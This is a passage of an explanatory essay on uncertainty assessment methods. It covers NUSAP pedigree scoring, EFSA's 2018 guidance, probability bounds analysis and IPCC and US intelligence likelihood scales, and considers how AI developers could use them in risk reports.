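### Disagreement between raters, and the cost

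If two raters give the same evidence different scores, the profile partly reflects who filled it in. Weidema (1998), in *Multi-user test of the Data Quality Matrix for product life cycle inventory*, asked seven people to score the same ten data sets. They agreed on most scores, and when they differed, it was usually by one level. Fewer than 10% of all scores differed in a way that affected the overall verdict on a data set. Weidema traced the reasons for the differences and reworded the matrix accordingly.

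Boone's results were much worse. The nine experts' agreement on the assumptions was poor on every criterion, with no value above 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because the statistic, a version of kappa, treats scores as unordered categories, so it counts a 2 and a 3 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4. But some of the disagreement was real. For example, the experts disagreed widely about whether salmonella can grow in minced pork below 10 °C. They also complained that "agreement among peers" was hard to score because they had to guess what other people would have assumed. Assumptions are probably harder to rate than data sets, which come with a date, a place and a method that anyone can look up.

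NUSAP's supporters accept that the scoring is partly subjective. PBL's *Strengths and limitations* recommends unambiguous matrices and several raters, but acknowledges that the choice of raters can also introduce bias. In Boone's exercise, several experts rated data from studies they had worked on. They had inside knowledge of how the data were produced, but also a motive to rate them generously.

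Stein, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *Cheat sheet for model uncertainty assessment*, adapted the pedigree matrix for drug models at the pharmaceutical company Novartis. They advise showing different reviewers' scores together so that readers can see where the reviewers disagree. They also say that thinking carefully about the uncertainty matters more than the exact scores. This seems right, and if so, the sentence justifying each score deserves more of a reader's attention than the score itself.

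The time required depends on how much discussion the assessors want. Weidema's raters needed less than ten minutes per data set. At that rate, one person could score the six links of the cyberattack example in an hour. Boone's workshop took 18 person-hours for 13 assumptions, or nearly one and a half person-hours each, not counting a trial workshop to train the participants. PBL describes a similar range, from a back-of-the-envelope sketch to long group discussions combined with a full simulation.

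PBL also lists as a weakness that the method suits only simple calculations with few parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the more optimistic conclusion of Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues. In response to this weakness, PBL doubts whether any method can effectively analyse the uncertainty of a complicated calculation. It is more practical to score only the inputs that could change the decision, as Boone's team did when it cut 39 assumptions to 13.

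### No use on AI risk so far

As of December 2026, no AI developer or outside evaluator appears to have published a NUSAP rating of an AI risk. The method allows it, and some published figures would benefit. One example is the average of 5.6 critical failures in the virus protocols from Anthropic's uplift trial. A rater might give the empirical basis of that figure a 3, because it comes from a small experiment with direct measurements. As a proxy it might get only a 1 or a 2, because the experts were writing about an existing virus and the threat was a novel weapon. That is close to the (4, 0) profile, and averaging the two scores would hide the figure's weakness as a proxy, which is what a reader most needs to know about it.

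The emissions matrix would need some changes first. It has no criterion for the age of data, although Boone's team wrote one into the levels for empirical basis, so that recent data score higher. Age matters a great deal for AI, because a success rate from last year's model may be a poor predictor of this year's. The life-cycle indicators for time and technology cover this and would be easy to add. It would also be useful to rate how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to perform at its best.

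Validation will cause more trouble, because almost every estimate about an AI catastrophe would score 0 or 1. Nobody has a record of such events to check against. Boone warns that a low score can reflect the limits of what anyone knows rather than bad research. But if nearly all catastrophe estimates score low, the criterion would hardly distinguish one from another. Assessors could get more out of it by scoring each step of a threat model separately. For example, they can compare how well an AI model breaks into test networks with how often criminals break into real ones, even if they can never check the estimate for the worst attack.

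## Combining and reporting uncertainty by the EFSA guidance of 2018

Pedigree scores show where the knowledge behind an assessment is weak, but not how far all the weaknesses together could change its conclusion. At EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, the assessors must judge this combined effect themselves and express the result as a probability if they can. Their 2018 guidance, by Benford and colleagues, covers everything EFSA assesses, from plant pests to pesticides.

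### From encouragement to obligation

In 2006 EFSA's Scientific Committee "strongly encouraged" the agency's expert panels to evaluate uncertainty systematically. The 2018 guidance made this an unconditional requirement. Assessors must now report in every assessment which sources of uncertainty they found and how these together affect the conclusion.

A companion volume, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), gives five reasons for the change. Scientific conclusions have to rest on evidence, and weighing evidence requires considering its uncertainties. Decision-makers need to know how far they can rely on an answer. EU law requires EFSA's risk assessments to be transparent. The other two reasons answer likely objections. Some laws require a yes or no, but assessors and officials can agree on how much certainty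 a "yes" requires. Some requests are urgent, but there are quick methods for those.

The companion volume also contains a neater argument. People ask EFSA a question because they are unsure of the answer and have something to decide. If it made no difference how uncertain the answer was, they could save everyone's time by guessing. (This overlooks officials who ask only because the law obliges them to, though they too have to decide how much to rely on the reply.)

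EFSA tested a draft of the guidance for a year from spring 2016, and every panel and unit applied it to at least one assessment. Some participants suggested that uncertainty analysis was irrelevant to certain kinds of work, but the committee examined their examples and disagreed. Many others disliked putting numbers on expert judgement. The committee told those who found the numbers too precise to give wider ranges. When others said they had no evidence to base a number on, it replied that they could not draw a scientific conclusion either. This second reply is hard to rebut, because a panel that writes "no concern" has already made some judgement about probability.

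The trial led EFSA to split a long draft into a short practical guide and the companion volume, and to revise the probability scale. Experience varied between fields. Hans Verhagen, then head of EFSA's risk assessment department, said in EFSA's *New uncertainty approach to make advice ‘more transparent and robust’* that plant health experts already analysed uncertainty explicitly, and that officials found this helpful when making decisions.

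### Who decides how much uncertainty is acceptable

EFSA's assessors describe the uncertainty, and the officials who receive their advice decide what to do about it. That decision involves costs, law and public values, on which a toxicologist has no special authority.

Officials sometimes still need an unqualified answer. For these cases, Benford and colleagues use practical certainty, a level of probability that decision-makers agree to treat as certain for the purpose at hand. If that level is 95%, assessors who are 97% sure that a product meets the definition of "safe" may write "safe" and put the 97% in an annex. If they are only 85% sure, they must either report the probability or say that they cannot conclude. Decision-makers can't always set a level in advance, because it may depend on costs they have not yet worked out. Assessors can then report results for several levels and leave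 the choice open.

### Four kinds of assessment

The work required for an uncertainty analysis depends on the kind of assessment. Assessments that follow a standard procedure, as many for pesticides and food additives do, require the least. The applicant supplies prescribed studies, and the assessors apply prescribed calculations that include safety margins. For example, they often use a factor of 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. Because the margins are meant to cover the usual uncertainties, the assessors look only for unusual ones, such as a badly reported study. If they find none, they report that they checked, and the uncertainty analysis is finished.

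Where no standard procedure exists, or the existing one does not fit, assessors carry out a case-specific assessment and have to consider every source of uncertainty they can identify. In an urgent assessment, they may judge all the uncertainties together in a single step, but they should still set aside some time to search for them, because rushing makes an assessment more uncertain.

The fourth kind of assessment creates or revises a standard procedure. Decision-makers say what the procedure should achieve and how reliably. The assessors then estimate the probability that it will do so across all the products it will cover, and adjust the margins until decision-makers are satisfied. Benford and colleagues call this calibration, and it justifies the light treatment of each later product. However, people accept many older procedures by convention, and the committee allowed panels to keep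 using uncalibrated ones until they next review them. Assessments that follow a standard procedure, the quickest kind in the guidance, can therefore depend on safety margins that nobody has properly tested.

### From a list of uncertainties to probabilities

A case-specific assessment starts with well-defined questions and a list of uncertainties. The assessors then prioritise the uncertainties that are large and have a strong influence on the result. A rough judgement of size and influence is enough at first. In the invented example of 20 AI-assisted cyberattacks a year, the success probability would be the first priority.

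Next, the assessors decide whether to divide the analysis into parts. Judging everything at once is quicker, but people are bad at combining probabilities in their heads. Benford and colleagues therefore recommend treating the larger uncertainties separately and combining them by calculation, leaving the smaller ones until the end. Beforehand, the assessors should draw a diagram of how the parts will fit together.

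Assessors then quantify each part, using suitable data where they exist and expert judgement otherwise. The most formal methods for collecting expert judgements take a lot of time, so EFSA reserves them for the uncertainties that matter most. The report names the experts and gives their reasoning without attributing views to individuals.

The committee says experts should judge how far a model's result might be from the true value. Experts often object that they cannot give a probability that a model is correct, and the committee agrees that they shouldn't try, because no model is entirely correct. For the cyberattacks, experts would judge how much the number of successes could differ if defenders adapt during the year, instead of whether the assumption of a constant success rate is correct.

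A precise probability is often unnecessary. Assessors can instead give a probability bound, such as "less than 10%", or choose from a standard scale.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 0–1% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 66–90% |
| Very likely | 90–95% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% |
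| Almost certain | 99–100% |

Assessors may also use "more likely than not" for any probability above 50%, combine neighbouring ranges, or specify their own range. Those unsure which range to choose can start with all nine and rule out the ones they do not believe. Assessors should choose a range by its numbers and always report those numbers beside the verbal term, since readers interpret the terms differently.

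Assessors should use the scale to express how sure they are, not how often something happens. They can describe the 53% probability of at least one successful attack next year as "about as likely as not (33–66%)". But a 1% success rate per attempt is a frequency, and calling it "almost impossible" would be misleading when criminals make 20 attempts a year.

### Adding up probability bounds

Probability bounds analysis can combine partial judgements even when no one knows how the uncertainties are related. Benford and colleagues give the example of a substance in food, where a person's intake is the concentration of the substance multiplied by the amount of food eaten. Experts judge that there is less than a 10% probability that the concentration exceeds 10 milligrams per kilogram, and less than a 5% probability that the amount eaten exceeds 0.2 kilograms a day. The probability that intake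 exceeds 10 × 0.2 = 2 milligrams a day is then less than 10% + 5% = 15%.

This works because intake can exceed 2 milligrams only if at least one of the inputs exceeds its limit. Call those two events *A* and *B*. Then

P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*) + P(*B*)

The bound holds however the events are connected, because a connection changes only the probability that both happen, which is subtracted from the sum. If the two probabilities were exactly 10% and 5%, the chance of at least one event would be 15% if they never happened together, 14.5% if they were independent, and 10% if *B* happened only when *A* did.

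The same calculation applies to the cyberattacks. So far the assessors have mostly assumed 20 attempts a year and a success rate of exactly 1% or 10%. Suppose they now accept that both assumptions could be wrong, and judge that there is less than a 10% probability of more than 30 attempts next year and less than a 5% probability that the true success rate is above 10%. The expected number of successes can exceed 30 × 10% = 3 only if at least one of these limits is exceeded. The probability that it exceeds 3 is therefore less than 10% + 5% = 15%.

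That holds even if a more capable AI model both attracts more criminals and makes each of them more successful, so the assessors do not have to estimate here how the two effects are connected.

The bound applies to the expected number of successful attacks, and the actual number can still be higher by chance. With 30 attempts at a 10% success rate, the chance of seven or more successes is about 2.6% if the attempts are independent. Adding this as a third term gives a probability of less than 18% for seven or more successful attacks next year.

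The result depends heavily on which limits the assessors choose. If they set the limit for the success rate at 1%, they would have to allow a probability of up to, say, 55% that the rate exceeds it, because they consider 1% and 10% equally credible. They could then say only that the probability of more than 0.3 expected successes is less than 65%. They may try several sets of limits to find a useful one, as long as they believe every judgement they enter and the judgements are consistent.

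Bounds also become useless when too many are combined. If ten inputs each have up to a 10% chance of exceeding their bounds, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 100%, so the combined bound excludes nothing. The assessors can instead give each input a full probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation, but they then have to specify how the inputs depend on each other.

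Dependence matters even more for a threat model in which every step has to happen. Suppose an attack requires three steps and the assessors give each one a probability of less than 20%. Multiplying gives less than 0.8% for the whole chain, which is correct if the steps are independent or if each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Otherwise the assessors can say only that the chain is no more likely than its least likely step, so the bound is 20%. A group that is able to build a weapon may well be more likely to use one, and assessors who multiply without accounting for such dependence could understate the risk by a factor of 25.

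### Three routes to the overall uncertainty

Even a careful calculation omits some sources of uncertainty. The bounds for the cyberattacks, for example, do not account for defenders who adapt, or for doubts about the experts who supplied the figures. Benford and colleagues offer three ways to reach a final statement that includes such uncertainties.

The quickest is to skip the calculation and judge all the identified uncertainties together. It is also the most approximate.

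A second way is to calculate what one can and then adjust the result by judgement. The cyberattack assessors might start from "less than 15%", consider everything it omits, and decide that "less than 30%" better describes what they know. People tend to stay too close to a calculated starting figure, so under the guidance, assessors should challenge their first adjustment by asking what could require a larger one.

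The slowest and most reliable way is to quantify the omitted uncertainties as a group and add them by calculation. Suppose the assessors judge the probability that the omissions would more than double the expected number of successes to be less than 10%. The expected number can then exceed 6 only if it was above 3 before allowing for the omissions, or if the omissions more than double it. The probability that it exceeds 6 is therefore less than 15% + 10% = 25%. Readers can see exactly how much the assessors allowed for the omissions, which is harder to see after an adjustment by judgement.

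### Uncertainties that stay outside the number

Sometimes assessors know about an uncertainty but cannot include it even roughly. EFSA calls this an unquantified uncertainty and requires a description of it next to the probability. Suppose that an AI developer will release a new version of its model in June, and the cyberattack assessors have no information about what it can do. They could write:

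- **Location:** the number of attempts and the success probability, from June onwards.
- **Cause:** criminals may switch to the new version, whose abilities nobody outside the company has tested.
- **Reason for giving no number:** the assessors have no test results and no description of the changes.
- **Assumption:** criminals use the current version all year.
- **Possible remedy:** test the new version before its release and revise the assessment.

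Assessors may not describe the uncertainty left out of their probability as "minor", "large" or "unlikely to matter". Such descriptions express an opinion about its size, which they should include in the probability.

The probability is valid only if the assumption holds. If the assessors write nothing, readers will usually suppose that the new version makes no difference. EFSA's 2008 statement on melamine, an industrial chemical, is a good example of open reporting. The assessors found that people with high exposure would exceed the tolerable daily intake, and said they did not know whether such high exposure might occur in Europe.

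The rule is strict and can leave decision-makers with several unranked problems, guessing which ones matter when the assessors are usually better placed to judge. Benford and colleagues acknowledge this and use it as a further argument for quantifying as much as possible. The rule is probably most useful before anyone writes the report, because assessors who want to call a problem minor must either put a figure on it or admit that they know less than the word "minor" suggests.

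EFSA leaves unknown unknowns out of both the number and the list because nobody can describe them. It expects decision-makers to remember that all scientific advice has this limit. They might, for example, treat a new technology differently from one studied for decades. EFSA's approach is less ambitious than Kaplan and Garrick's proposal to estimate a probability for an "other" category, but it avoids basing an estimate on a short and possibly irrelevant record.

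Assessors should report a result as "inconclusive" when they cannot exclude any part of the scale from 0 to 100%, or when the law requires a plain answer and they have not reached practical certainty. They should consider doing so when their conclusion relies on an assumption so doubtful that they could not justify offering the conclusion as advice. The cyberattack assessors would face that choice if the new version were due in January instead of June, because their assumption would then cover almost the whole year.

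### One probability or two statements

NUSAP's supporters put a grade for the evidence next to the number. Followers of the risk researcher Terje Aven do the same, rating the "strength of knowledge" behind a probability as strong, moderate or weak. EFSA lets its assessors use such ratings while they work, but wants the final probability itself to account for the quality of the evidence.

Benford and colleagues argue that a rating of the evidence does not give decision-makers the possible answers or the probability of each. Uncertainty also does not vary consistently with the quality or amount of evidence. Two studies of equal quality can produce ranges of different widths, and new evidence sometimes increases uncertainty by revealing a problem nobody had considered. The committee found NUSAP useful for deciding which uncertainties to work on first, but thought its pedigree criteria ambiguous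 and noted that the method does not assess the combined effect of the uncertainties. For how meaningful the output is, it gave NUSAP the lowest of five grades and probability bounds analysis the highest.

The committee also departed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose guidance allows authors to quantify uncertainty when the evidence is robust or agreement is high. EFSA holds that a probability can represent any state of the evidence, as long as the question is well defined. If the evidence is poor, the probability should be less extreme or the range wider.

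The opposing view has recently appeared in AI research. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers test hiring software for unfairness. Only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of the time researchers reported results without any estimate of variability. Wilson and colleagues recommend giving a range of probabilities together with a rating of the knowledge behind it. They intend the rating to help people outside the assessment team decide what to do, such as whether to collect more data, and not to grade the assessors' work, because a careful team may have only poor data.

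A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. For example, two teams might each give the next cyberattack a 5.5% chance of success. One team has records of 1,000 similar attacks, of which 55 succeeded. The other has a guess, to which it gives about as much weight as records of 20 attacks. If five of the next 20 attacks succeed, the first team's estimate rises to about 6% and the second team's to about 15%. Anyone making a long-term decision would want to know in advance how much new evidence could change the estimate.

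EFSA handles this case well. The teams should report a probability distribution for the underlying success rate, and the second team's would be much wider. A single yes-or-no fact, such as whether a particular AI model is hiding its abilities from its testers, is harder to handle. Assessors can still report a range, such as 10–33%, but the two EFSA documents explain ranges differently. In the guidance, a range means that the assessors would expect to settle on a figure inside it if they took more time. In the companion volume, assessors may also widen a range because their evidence is weak. A reader who sees "10–33%" therefore cannot tell whether the range reflects limited time or weak evidence.

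It therefore seems best to keep both statements but use them for different purposes. The probability should include everything the assessors know, weak evidence included, so that a decision-maker can use it without adjusting it. The description next to it should explain what the evidence is and how easily new findings could change the figure. The assessors should also state that they have already allowed for the weak evidence, because a cautious reader may otherwise allow for it again. Readers could make the same mistake with Wilson and colleagues' combination of a range and a rating unless the evaluators explain how the two are related.

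In practice the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. EFSA's assessors must list their sources of uncertainty and explain how they evaluated each one. A reader of the full report can therefore find much of what a strength-of-knowledge rating would summarise, though someone who reads only the executive summary may not.

### How panels have used the guidance

EFSA introduced the guidance in stages. Panels whose work does not directly concern product approvals began to apply it in autumn 2018, according to EFSA's later *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Assessments of pesticides, food additives and other regulated products were to follow once EFSA had learned from the first group.

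The panels have since applied the guidance with very different amounts of effort. For a report on atypical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, the working group listed and discussed its uncertainties, then agreed on probability ranges by consensus. The *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* states that the ranges did not come from precise calculations. Consensus is the quickest of the three methods, but groups that reach it tend to be overconfident.

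The *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* describes how experts combined calculation with judgement when they reassessed bisphenol A, a chemical used in food packaging. They had already quantified many uncertainties by answering two earlier questions. They then listed those that their answers covered only partly or not at all, including some raised in a public consultation. To account for these, they revised the probability that the lowest relevant dose lay above or below the value EFSA planned to use as its reference point, rather than their whole probability distribution. This saved work by concentrating on the part of the distribution that could affect the conclusion.

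Assessments of regulated products have followed the guidance to some extent. The *Statement on the active substance flupyradifurone*, an insecticide, includes expert elicitation about how far evidence from the French and Dutch authorities should change EFSA's earlier assessments. The team departed from the protocol it had written in advance by adding a third question, because the original two did not fully match the aim of the assessment, and it recorded the change. In nutrition, the *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for preformed vitamin A* notes that the panel also took the guidance into account.

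EFSA has also continued to work on the standard procedures, and between March and May 2026 it consulted the public on an update of the default values that many assessments use when measurements are missing. The new *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* clarifies that default values are typical figures, whereas uncertainty factors tend to be cautious. An assessor who mistakes a typical value for a cautious one will assume a safety margin that does not exist.

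These cases show that experts in quite different fields can follow the procedure, but not whether conclusions that EFSA's experts call 90% likely turn out to be true about nine times in ten. Checking that would require comparing the judgements with later findings, and some questions about slow or rare harms may never get a clear answer.

### What AI developers can borrow

An AI developer could adopt the reporting rules without changing anything else. Anthropic's verdict on novel weapons in February 2026 was "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Under EFSA's rules, "low" would need a probability and a definition of the event. Anthropic would have to drop "substantial", because the probability should express any opinion about the size of the uncertainty. If Anthropic could not quantify some part of the uncertainty, it would describe that part and state what it had assumed. The probability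 could be a bound such as "less than 5%", which would give colleagues who found it too high or too low a specific figure to dispute.

EFSA's shortcut for standard procedures does not transfer to AI risk assessments. AI developers' thresholds, such as Anthropic's limit of 1.8 critical failures in a virus protocol, resemble standard elements, but no one has calibrated them in EFSA's sense by estimating how often a model that passes would still contribute to a catastrophe. Until someone does, passing a test cannot replace an uncertainty analysis, and every risk report on a new model is a case-specific assessment. A developer with only a few weeks before a release can use EFSA's method for urgent assessments, provided that the conclusion reflects the limited time.

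The division of roles is even harder to reproduce. A pesticide company supplies data to EFSA but does not write EFSA's conclusions, and EFSA excludes experts from discussions where they have a conflict of interest. An AI developer's assessors work for the company whose product they assess, and the same company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside reviewers such as METR can disagree publicly, but they do not make the decision.

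One of EFSA's rules could do harm in this setting. It lets assessors answer a simpler question than the one that matters, such as a question about a few countries instead of the whole EU, if the decision-makers accept the simpler one as a basis for their decision. The assessors then do not have to analyse the gap between the two questions. A developer that is both assessor and decision-maker could ask whether its AI model breaks into a test network, declare that question sufficient, and leave out all the uncertainty about real criminals and real networks. Developers that borrow the guidance should drop this exemption and account for the gap when they estimate the probability. Before they see the test results, they should also publish the level of risk they would accept, so that the assessors cannot adjust it to fit the answer.

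## Choosing words for likelihood and confidence

Many people read only the summary of an assessment, where the result may be a single word such as "low". That word could describe how likely an event is or how strong the evidence is. Assessors need separate terms for the two because an estimate of high or low likelihood can rest on either strong or weak evidence.

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
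|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | Criminals will send a fraudulent email to a large hospital next month. They have done so every month for years. | Criminals will adopt an AI model's next version within a month. They did so with the last version, and nobody has checked earlier ones. |
| **Unlikely** | The next attack will succeed. Only 10 of the last 1,000 similar attacks did. | One attack will close all of a country's hospitals next year. Three consultants doubt it, but they have no cases to go on. |

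A confidence rating describes the strength of the evidence behind a judgement, not how likely the event is. If assessors write that they have "low confidence that an attack will close the hospitals", some readers will conclude that such an attack is improbable, when the assessors may only have meant that they had little evidence either way.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a scheme for separating statements of likelihood from statements of confidence. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) describe it in the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

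To choose a confidence level for a finding, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement about the finding as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings, without a formula, to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings without a confidence level.

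Likelihood has its own scale of seven terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. Authors use it when statistics, models or expert judgement can support a probability. Their confidence should then be high or very high, and if it is, they need not state it. A reader who knows this rule can take "unlikely" with no confidence rating as a sign of good evidence. The drawback is that a poorly understood danger may get a confidence rating but no probability.

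Two of the note's smaller rules are useful for catastrophic risks. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. The cyberattack assessors would break this rule if they described their 53% chance of a successful attack that way but could not defend the equal weights behind it. Authors should also rate a cause separately from its effect. For example, assessors may be almost certain that a particular pathogen would kill millions if someone released it, but know very little about whether anyone could make it.

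### The American intelligence standard

*Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood refers to an event, and confidence refers to the basis for the analyst's judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so "We have low confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rule. An analyst could instead write, "An attack is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement because it relies on one informant." Analysts should also explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, which new signs would change it.

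ICD 203 also has seven likelihood terms, with a set of synonyms such as "remote" and "probable". Its probability ranges are quite different from the IPCC's.

| IPCC term | Range | ICD 203 term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
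| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An American analyst would call an event with a 40% probability "unlikely", while an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so its "unlikely" includes a probability of 1%, which the American analyst's "unlikely" excludes. EFSA's scale differs from both, so an AI developer that borrows any of these words should name the scale.

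Neither vocabulary seems to have changed by 2026. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for workshops held that February, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements and mentions that a review of the panel's procedures is due. IPCC (2026) expected the workshops to guide authors working on its next assessment, so changes may follow. The US Intelligence Community lists June 2023 as the latest approval date for its standards. The amendments to ICD 203 cover staff training and an ombudsman for complaints, and do not change the seven ranges.

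In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst proposes replacing the seven probability ranges in ICD 203 with a simpler scale of four. The analyst reports that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework, and also argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. But five of the seven existing ranges are between 10 and 25 points wide, so analysts rarely have to be that precise.

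### What readers think the words mean

Official definitions help only if readers follow them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether they do, with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some slightly altered, and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. They also gave the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant.

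The volunteers were split into four groups. One group saw only the sentences. Another could click a button to see the IPCC's table of definitions. The other two saw a range of numbers printed next to each term; one group saw the official range and the other saw a narrower range within it. The table below gives one median estimate for the two groups without printed ranges and one for the two groups with them.

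| Term | Official range | Median without a printed range | Median with a printed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers consistently interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than intended. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without printed numbers, readers' median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same.

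Having the table available helped only a little, raising the share of volunteers whose whole range fitted the official one from 6% to 13.5%, averaged over the four terms. Printing numbers in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%, but still left a lot of misunderstanding. Even when the screen showed a range below 10% for "very unlikely", at least half of the volunteers gave a best estimate of 17% or more.

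The researchers had created some of the "unlikely" sentences by reversing positive ones, which could make the wording awkward, as in a claim that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. This awkwardness probably doesn't explain much of the error, because Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

A much larger study gave similar results. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with access to the table of definitions or with the range printed beside each term. In every sample, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the ranges brought their estimates closer to the official definitions, made the terms easier to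 tell apart and reduced the differences between languages.

These experiments measured what members of the public understood but didn't test how they made decisions. Officials and company directors might do better, but assessors shouldn't count on it when printing a range takes only a few characters.

Budescu also wants the IPCC to change the ranges to match everyday usage. His group derived new ranges from American responses and tested them on Australian and British ones. About 40% of the estimates were consistent with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's, partly because the new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are wider. But widening the range for "very unlikely" makes the term even less informative about a rare catastrophe.

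A printed range can also hide a disagreement. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* (Shaping Tomorrow's World) points out that "between 0.1 and 0.9" could mean that every expert accepts the whole range, or that some experts say 0.1 and others 0.9. To avoid this problem, the cyberattack assessors should print both of their success rates instead of summarising them as "1–10%", because readers would naturally think of 5%, which the assessors consider wrong.

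Vague descriptions of events can also affect how people interpret likelihood terms. The volunteers in Illinois gave "likely" higher values in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold days than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suspect that the vagueness of the first event contributed to this difference, although the sentences also differed in other ways. This is another reason to define the question before choosing a term for the answer.

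In 2018, EFSA told its assessors to print numbers beside verbal terms. Its 2019 guidance on communicating uncertainty explains how to communicate each form of statement an assessment might contain, including probabilities and descriptions of unquantified uncertainties. The advice differs for "entry", "informed" and "technical" audiences. Communications staff write for the first two and scientific assessors for the third. The guidance is based on published research and two EFSA studies, and on judgement and reasoning where evidence was incomplete or missing. Its advice to pair words with numbers therefore has better support than some of its other recommendations.

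### Do authors use the confidence scale consistently?

The 2010 revision aimed partly at consistent use across the IPCC, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010). *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC special reports, notes complaints that Fifth Assessment Report authors still applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. The problem has become more important because authors now use confidence terms much more often.

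American analysts have similar difficulties. A paper by the National Intelligence University (2024) calls applying ICD 203 "a struggle" because the directive never defined its confidence levels. Repeated revisions of the guidance had not solved the problem, so one analyst may report "moderate confidence" where another would report "high".

In a January 2026 preprint, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues object that IPCC confidence ratings often come from expert judgement instead of a transparent, repeatable process. For studies of how past climate policies worked, they propose basing the ratings on systematic reviews, which use a stated method to find and appraise all the relevant research. Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note, is a co-author of the preprint.

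The 2010 note partly answers this criticism. Mastrandrea and colleagues deliberately left the link between evidence and confidence flexible and required a "traceable account" in which authors describe the evidence, the agreement and their reasoning. Two teams may therefore choose different levels, but a reader can see why. The IPCC's workshop briefing also defends human judgement, on the grounds that experts may know things that are not yet published, and treats more structured methods as a complement. One such method is GRADE, a framework for rating a body of evidence, in which reviewers typically consider bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and journals' tendency to publish only some results.

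The reply works for readers who have the full report and time to check it, but it is little help to someone comparing two ratings in a summary. Systematic reviews could make those ratings more comparable where many studies exist, as they do for some climate policies. Few AI threat models have been studied that much, so AI developers would have to rely mostly on the written account.

Likelihood terms can also be inconsistent. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) observes that IPCC authors calculate likelihoods with both frequentist statistics, which concern how often a method would give certain results, and Bayesian statistics, which concern degrees of belief. Dethier concludes that the terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some method. If so, a decision-maker cannot simply treat an IPCC "likely" as a degree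 of belief when calculating, for example, whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Assessors can avoid this problem by stating which kind of probability they are reporting.

### Catastrophes at the bottom of the scale

Verbal scales are least informative for very rare events. Both one in 200 and one in a million fall within the IPCC's lowest range, "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)", although the first is 5,000 times as likely as the second. EFSA's lowest range also runs from 0 to 1%. ICD 203 has no term for either, because its ranges start at 1%.

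For a catastrophe, this difference can change what should be done. Suppose an event would kill ten million people. A yearly probability of one in 200 means 50,000 expected deaths a year, and one in a million means ten. A safeguard that halves the risk prevents 25,000 expected deaths a year in the first case and five in the second. The right term also depends on the period. A risk of one in 200 is "exceptionally unlikely" in a single year but "unlikely" over 50 years, because the chance of at least one event rises to about 22% if the yearly probability stays the same and the years are independent. At one in a million, the 50-year chance is about one in 20,000.

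The problem can arise even above 1%. R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021) gives the example of the IPCC's finding that the world's land and oceans are "very unlikely" to turn from absorbing greenhouse gases to emitting them by 2100. Whether that probability is nearer 1% or 10% could greatly change the overall risk from climate change. In AI risk reports, "very low" and "low" are even harder to interpret if the developer doesn't give a range for them.

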